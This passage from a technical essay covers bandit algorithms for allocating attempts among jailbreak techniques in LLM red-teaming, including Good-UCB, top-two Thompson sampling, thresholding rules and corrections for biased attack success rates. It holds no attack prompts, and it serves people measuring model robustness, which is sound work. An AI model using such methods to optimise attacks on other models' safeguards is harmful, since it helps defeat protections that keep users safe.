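The same idea applies to harmful goals or scenarios. By default, Damianakis and Psounis stop working on a scenario after its first success, which saves attempts for the rest. If goals are sampled at random, however, the program may keep drawing ones for which an attack has already succeeded. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) addresses a similar problem that arose in power-grid security. Each request to an "expert" returns a random item, and the aim is to find as many different dangerous items as possible, so repeats don't count.

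The Good-UCB rule estimates the chance that the next request to an expert will find a new dangerous item. It divides the number of dangerous items seen exactly once by the number of requests, then adds a bonus for experts with few requests. If many items have been seen only once, many others probably remain unseen.

Suppose technique A succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts at randomly chosen goals, but those successes cover only 12 goals, two of which it achieved exactly once. Its estimate is 2/50 = 0.04. Technique B succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts, and those successes cover nine goals, eight of which it achieved exactly once, so its estimate is 8/50 = 0.16. If no goal appears under both techniques, Good-UCB would choose B next, while Thompson sampling on success rates would almost always choose A.

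A poor choice also does less lasting damage in this problem than in an ordinary bandit, because the items that it fails to find are still there to be found later. But equal division can still be slow. For large sets of equal size with no overlap, Bubeck and his co-authors show that the time needed to bring every expert's share of unfound dangerous items below λ is proportional to

Σ ln(q_i/λ) for the best strategy, and K · max ln(q_i/λ) for equal division,

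where q_i is the initial share of dangerous items for expert i, and the sum covers the experts with q_i above λ. If one of ten experts starts at 50% and the others at 10%, reaching 5% everywhere takes equal division 2.7 times as long. Good-UCB approaches the best possible time as the sets grow, so adaptive selection can improve coverage when it rewards new discoveries instead of repeated successes.

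### Finding the single best technique

Thompson sampling is slow to confirm which technique is best because it rarely tries the alternatives once one technique looks strong. If one option has a 95% probability of being the best, Thompson sampling tries the others only about once in 20 attempts (Russo, 2016, *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*).

Russo's alternative, top-two Thompson sampling, begins with an ordinary draw from each posterior. With probability β, usually 1/2, it uses the winner. Otherwise it keeps making new draws until a different technique wins, and uses that one. If w_k is technique k's ordinary selection probability, its new one is

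w_k · [β + (1 − β) · Σ_{j≠k} w_j/(1 − w_j)].

The first term covers draws that k wins and the program keeps. The sum covers draws that another technique j wins and the program rejects, after which k wins the redraw. In the earlier batch of 40 attempts, the ordinary probabilities were 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and almost zero for C. Top-two sampling with β = 1/2 would give A and B 20 attempts each and C practically none. Taking the top two techniques from one draw gave C 1.7 attempts, because C could come second even with no realistic chance of being the best.

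Russo tested top-two sampling on five options with success rates from 0.1 to 0.5. It needed fewer than half as many attempts as equal division to reach the same confidence in the best option. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more attempts than top-two sampling to reach 95% confidence, and over 250% more to reach 99%. By the time confidence reached 99.9%, about half of top-two sampling's attempts had gone to the best option and most of the rest to the second best. Top-two sampling therefore doesn't fix poor coverage, because it soon gives few attempts to techniques that are unlikely to be the best.

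*Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to any rewards within fixed limits. It also shows that the first candidate can be the technique with the best observed rate, without a random draw. In a batch with β = 1/2, about half of the attempts would then go to that technique, and the redraws would spread the rest among the other techniques.

Collecting successes conflicts with identifying the best technique in bandit problems generally. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) defines simple regret as the gap between the best arm's success rate and that of the arm finally recommended. It proves that the lower a rule's guaranteed regret during the search, the higher its simple regret must be in the worst cases. In a very long run, equal division eventually gives better recommendations than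 a rule with logarithmic regret. For small and moderate numbers of attempts, however, rules designed for low regret can recommend better arms than equal division does, so the theorem is not a reason to divide 500 attempts evenly.

### Classifying every technique

A technique with one success in 500 attempts counts as covered, but a tester may care only about techniques that succeed at least, say, 20% of the time. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare finding the best few arms to a contest and finding all arms above a threshold to an exam. Their rule tries each technique once and then always chooses the one with the lowest value of

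√n_i · (|observed rate − τ| + m),

where n_i is the number of attempts with technique i, τ is the threshold, and m is a margin within which errors don't matter. A low value means that the technique is close to the threshold, has had few attempts, or both.

Suppose τ = 0.2 and m = 0, and technique A has 15 successes in 25 attempts, B has 3 in 10, and C has none in 9. Their values are 2.0, 0.32 and 0.6, so the next attempt goes to B, which has the lowest. A has the highest success rate but needs more attempts the least, because its rate is already far above the threshold. Thompson sampling would usually choose A.

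The rule is deterministic, so in a parallel run it would send a whole batch to B. If n_i included pending attempts, the rule would split a batch of 40 into about 37 attempts with B and about 3 with C.

Locatelli and his co-authors prove that, up to constants, the worst-case probability of making any error falls no faster under any other rule than under theirs. But by that measure, misclassifying one technique is as bad as misclassifying ten. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, instead minimise the expected number of errors, which is closer to what a tester listing vulnerabilities needs.

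No rule can reliably classify a large library of techniques from a few hundred attempts. With 500 attempts and 34 techniques, the average is about 15 attempts per technique, which gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points near a success rate of 20%. If every technique's true rate were 10 points above or below the threshold, about one in six would be misclassified.

The threshold must also be higher than the judge's false-positive rate. With a 14% false-positive rate and a 10% threshold, more attempts would only make the program more likely to classify a useless technique as one that works.

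## Can success rates measured under these rules be trusted?

The ASR of an adaptive run depends on how the selector divided the attempts, as well as on the target:

expected ASR = Σ_k (expected share of attempts with technique k) · θ_k.

The target determines each technique's success rate, but the share of attempts each technique gets depends on the rule, batch size and run length. For the earlier library with success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, Thompson sampling has an expected ASR of 40% if it makes 500 attempts in one batch, about 50% in two batches, and 53% to 57% in ten. Horal and colleagues' four rules gave ASRs from 29% to 70.5% on a single model.

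Using different selection rules on two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose three techniques succeed against model X at rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and against model Y at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Round-robin testing of X gives an expected attack success rate (ASR) of 40%. An adaptive rule that spends 90% of its attempts on Y's best technique and splits the rest evenly gives an expected ASR of 47%, so Y looks weaker even though every technique works less often against it. Weighting the techniques equally on both models corrects this, giving 40% for X and 30% for Y.

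Using the same rule both times doesn't fully solve the problem. In a long adaptive run, the ASR approaches the success rate of the best technique, however well the others work. If X's developers completely block the second and third techniques, the adaptive ASR stays near 60%, and may rise a little because the selector settles on the best technique sooner. With equal weights, the ASR falls from 40% to 20%.

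*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argues that two ASRs are comparable only if their underlying probabilities can be meaningfully compared. Its example is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding patients would not make that comparison meaningful. In an adaptive run, the underlying probability depends on the library, the rule, the batch size and the budget, so changing any of these between runs changes what the ASR measures.

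A tester may still want the ASR of the whole procedure, for example to predict how well an attacker with the same selector would do. The usual formula for independent attempts understates the uncertainty in that rate. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) fits a simulator to the recorded data, uses it to estimate a rule's average reward, and accounts for the simulator's errors. In that paper, standard intervals for independent data often contained the true value less frequently than they should.

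### Why a technique's observed rate tends to be too low

Measuring each technique separately avoids the problem of shares, but adaptive selection also biases each technique's observed success rate. Suppose a technique has a true success rate of 0.5, and the selector tries it a second time only if the first attempt succeeds.

| Verdicts | Probability | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.5 | 0 |
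| Success, failure | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Success, success | 0.25 | 1 |

The expected observed rate is 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375. A failed first attempt leaves the observed rate at zero, while a successful one leads to another attempt, which on average pulls the rate back towards 0.5.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens generally, under two conditions. First, improving a technique's record must never make the selector less likely to choose it. Second, when the selector doesn't choose a technique, that technique's results must not affect which other one it picks. The greedy rule, epsilon-greedy, a version of UCB and Thompson sampling meet both conditions. With any of them, every technique's expected observed rate after a fixed number of attempts is at or below its true rate, even for the best technique.

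The bias is an average over many possible runs, so a technique can still look too strong in a single run. Nie and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of Thompson sampling with five options, and all five measured averages were too low in only 7% of the runs.

The bias also depends on how readily a rule returns to a technique after a bad start. In the simulations by Nie and colleagues, epsilon-greedy's bias practically disappeared in long runs, because its random picks keep adding results for every option. With the greedy rule and two options whose draws had a standard deviation of 1, the bias was still −0.20 after 1,000 draws. Optimistic initialisation behaves like the greedy rule once real results outweigh its high starting estimates. Suppose a technique starts with one imaginary success and is dropped when its estimated success rate falls below the leading technique's 0.6. If its true rate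 is 0.5, its observed rate when dropped averages about 0.23.

Larger batches reduce the bias. If the selector makes ten attempts with this technique, and ten more only if at least five succeed, the expected observed rate is 0.469 instead of 0.375.

The posterior that Thompson sampling uses is still valid, because the same prior and verdicts give the same posterior however the selector chose its attempts. But it is guaranteed to be calibrated only on average, over techniques whose true success rates follow the prior. An interval from a flat prior can still be badly off for one particular technique, or for a library in which most techniques rarely work.

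### When the bias changes direction

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the size of the bias as

bias = − Cov(observed rate, number of attempts) / E[number of attempts].

In the example with one or two attempts, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of attempts is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. The bias is negative because adaptive selection gives more attempts to techniques with good records. If good results instead ended a record early, the covariance would be negative and the bias positive.

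Observed success rates are too high on average when the program stops using a technique after its first success, as in the removal method for improving coverage. Shin and colleagues show that a technique with a true success rate of θ then has an expected observed rate of θ·ln(1/θ)/(1 − θ). This is 0.40 when the true rate is 0.2, and 0.16 when it is 0.05. A tester who uses removal should therefore report which techniques worked, but not treat their observed rates as estimates of their true rates.

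Choosing which technique to report has a similar effect. If ten techniques all succeed 30% of the time and each gets 25 attempts, the highest of the ten observed rates averages about 44%. A selector can have all these biases at once. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported arm's average is always biased upward under one such rule, which samples with UCB and stops when one arm has most of the attempts. They leave open whether this holds for other rules that search for the best arm.

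Stopping early saves money. In Conffab's *Multi-Armed Bandits*, a talk from a 2026 developer conference, Ron Au recommends running an evaluation until it reaches, say, 95% confidence in the best model, rather than for a fixed number of prompts. This may be a good way to choose a winner, but to report the winner's success rate, a tester should run new attempts with it and decide how many in advance.

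### Weighting each verdict by its selection probability

If the program knows how likely it was to choose a technique for each attempt, it can correct the estimate. Inverse-probability weighting divides each verdict by the selection probability:

estimated θ_k = (1/T) · Σ y_t / w_k(t), summed over the attempts t that used technique k,

where T is the number of attempts in the whole run, y_t is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and w_k(t) is the selection probability of technique k at attempt t. A success at a selection probability of 0.25 counts as four successes, standing in for the three other times out of four when the selector would have chosen something else. At each attempt, technique k contributes w_k · θ_k / w_k = θ_k on average, so the estimate is unbiased.

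The weighting requires some chance of a second attempt after a failure, so suppose the chance of a second attempt is 0.1 after a failure and 0.9 after a success. The plain observed rate now averages 0.4, and the weighted estimate averages exactly 0.5. But if the technique fails first, gets a second attempt and succeeds, that success counts as ten, which divided by two attempts gives an estimated success rate of 5, or 500%. This happens in one run out of 40, and the weighted estimate would average less than 0.5 without those runs.

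Weighting can add more error through this variance than it removes by correcting the bias. For epsilon-greedy in short runs, Nie and colleagues found that weighting made the mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain average. Their own method, which calculates how likely the recorded sequence of choices was under the rule, reduced the error to between 52% and 94% of the plain average's. However, it needs extra random noise in the selector's choices, so a tester must plan for it before the run.

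The selection rule determines how large the weights can get. The next table assumes ten techniques and ε = 0.1.

| Rule | Selection probabilities | Lowest possible | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Known from the formula | ε/K = 0.01 | 100 |
| Thompson sampling | From an integral or by simulation | Can approach 0 | No limit |
| Optimistic initialisation | 1 for one technique, 0 for the rest | 0 | Cannot be used |

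Estimates under epsilon-greedy can be imprecise even with a limit on the weights. A technique that gets 1% of 500 attempts has only five verdicts. If its success rate is 0.3, the standard error is 0.24 for the weighted estimate and 0.20 for the plain average.

With Thompson sampling, the program has to estimate the selection probabilities by repeating the draws. With 10,000 repeats, it can estimate a probability of 0.25 to within about 0.004. But in the 40-attempt example, technique C had a selection probability of 0.00005. Most simulations of 10,000 draws would estimate it as zero, and a single success with C would have a weight of 20,000.

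Weighting by selection probability can't correct success rates measured under optimistic initialisation. When this rule doesn't choose a technique, that technique had no chance of selection, so no later verdict can be weighted to stand in for the missing one. Breaking ties at random gives each tied technique a chance of selection, but only while there are ties.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, reduce the variance by starting from a guess m of the technique's success rate, such as the average of its earlier verdicts. Every attempt in the run contributes m, and an attempt with technique k also contributes (y − m)/w_k. The result is unbiased even if the guess is poor. With a correct guess, a success rate of 0.5 and a selection probability of 0.1, the variance per attempt is 2.5 instead of 4.75.

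The next step is to give less weight to attempts made when the selection probability, w_k, was low. The variance of an attempt's contribution is roughly proportional to 1/w_k, so multiplying the contribution by √w_k makes every attempt add about the same variance. This weighting introduces a small bias that disappears in long runs, and it allows confidence intervals based on the normal distribution.

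In simulations with three arms and up to 100,000 attempts, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals around the plain average contained it far too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly equal. The method requires a minimum selection probability for each arm. For Thompson sampling in these simulations, the minimum was t^(−0.7)/3 at attempt t, which guarantees each arm an average of only about six of the first 500 attempts. For deterministic rules, Hadad and colleagues point to confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid at every point in a run, so a tester can stop at any time. They need no selection probabilities but are often wide.

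### Analysing one batch at a time

The selection probabilities don't change within a batch, so each batch is a small randomised experiment, and a technique's observed success rate in any batch that includes it is unbiased. If verdicts return one at a time instead, the program must record a new set of probabilities for each attempt. A first batch under Thompson sampling with equal priors also samples techniques uniformly from the library, so its ASR can be compared between models. With 50 attempts and an ASR near 40%, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points.

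Pooling the counts from all the batches brings back the bias, because the size of a technique's later samples depends on its earlier verdicts. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) shows that pooling also distorts tests of whether two techniques differ. If the techniques are equally good, which one gets most of the later attempts depends on chance. The standardised difference between their pooled averages then doesn't follow a normal distribution, even with very large batches, so ordinary tests too often find a difference where none exists.

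Their solution is to compare the arms within each batch, divide the difference by its standard error, and combine the results:

Z = (Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_B) / √B, for B batches.

Suppose A succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts in the first batch and B in 6 of 20. A success-or-failure verdict has a variance of at most 0.25, and using that maximum for every attempt gives Z_1 = 1.90. In the second batch, A succeeds in 18 of 30 attempts and B in 4 of 10, so Z_2 = 1.10. The combined value is 3.00/√2 = 2.12, just above the usual significance cutoff of 1.96.

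This test isn't affected if the success rates of techniques A and B fall equally between batches, perhaps because of a patch, since it always compares them under the same conditions. In simulations with batches of 25 and selection probabilities kept between 0.1 and 0.9, it controlled false positives better than Hadad and colleagues' method in runs of up to about 300 attempts. From about 500 attempts, their method also controlled false positives and detected real differences slightly more often, as long as the success rates didn't change over time.

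However, the test needs attempts with both techniques in every batch, and its theory assumes a few large batches. In a batch of 50 with 34 techniques, most pairs would have one or two attempts with each technique. The test works best for comparing two or three leading techniques that the tester picked in advance.

### Recent work on evaluating language models

Researchers who rank language models face the same problem, because platforms often use earlier votes to choose which pair of models to show a user. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that different sampling policies can produce different rankings, even with unlimited votes, if the statistical model behind the ranking is only approximately right. They use inverse-probability weighting so that the target of the estimate doesn't depend on the sampling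 policy. They also add predictions from a judge model and use human votes to correct its errors, which cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments. They prove that the platform must continue some random sampling to get reliable estimates as long as the judge is imperfect.

Adaptive selection can make estimates more precise if that is its purpose. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, choose benchmark questions partly to reduce uncertainty about a model's accuracy. Their intervals were as narrow as those from uniform sampling with up to five times as many questions. A selector that instead seeks successful attacks may leave most success rates very uncertain. Adaptive selection also does not always help much, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which uniform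 sampling may be competitive.

Two other papers study samplers that look for failures, a task close to red-teaming. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests where a model often fails, then uses weights to recover the overall failure rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) tests explanations of a model's internal workings and samples more heavily near known counterexamples. Both mix the adaptive sampler with a fixed share of the original distribution so that no weight can become very large.

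### Reserving part of every batch

A red-teamer can do the same by reserving a share r of every batch for techniques chosen uniformly at random, while Thompson sampling chooses the rest. The selection probability of technique k becomes

(1 − r) · w_k + r/K,

which never falls below r/K. In a batch of 50 with r = 0.2, ten attempts are reserved. Over ten batches, that makes 100 attempts whose allocation doesn't depend on any verdict, so their ASR is an unbiased estimate of the average success rate across the library. Their verdicts can still update the posteriors.

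The goals for the reserved attempts should also be chosen at random. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes how a router that sends harder prompts to larger models makes those models look worse than they are. A selector that used one technique mainly for difficult goals would make that technique look worse in the same way.

In the library with success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the 100 reserved attempts out of 500 produce about 20 fewer successes than always using the best technique would. Those 100 attempts alone estimate the average success rate with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. If Thompson sampling gives nearly all of the other 400 attempts to the best technique, weighting all 500 by their selection probabilities lowers the standard error to about 4.3 points. Also starting from a good guess of each technique's success rate, as Hadad and colleagues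 do, lowers it to about 3.7.

A standard error of 3.7 points per run is still rather imprecise. It gives a tester an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models only if the difference is about 15 points or more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a general warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. In a library of 34 techniques, 100 reserved attempts give about three per technique, which may be enough to estimate the library's average success rate but not the rate for each technique. A tester who mainly wants to compare models should therefore reserve a larger share of attempts, or replace the adaptive rule with a fixed number of attempts per technique.

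Epsilon-greedy already includes a reserved share of attempts, because its random picks sample the library uniformly. The program only needs to record which picks were random, including those that happened to select the leading technique. With ε = 0.3 and 200 attempts per run, as in Horal and colleagues' experiments, about 60 attempts per run would be random picks.

For every attempt, the log should record the technique, the batch, the selection probability, the verdict and whether the attempt was reserved. The tester can't always reconstruct the probabilities afterwards, particularly if the program used quotas or took the top few techniques from one draw. Alongside the overall ASR, the tester should report the number of attempts and successes for each technique and the size of the reserved share, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends reporting for adaptive evaluations. Another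 tester could then estimate the ASR for a different mix of techniques without running new attempts.
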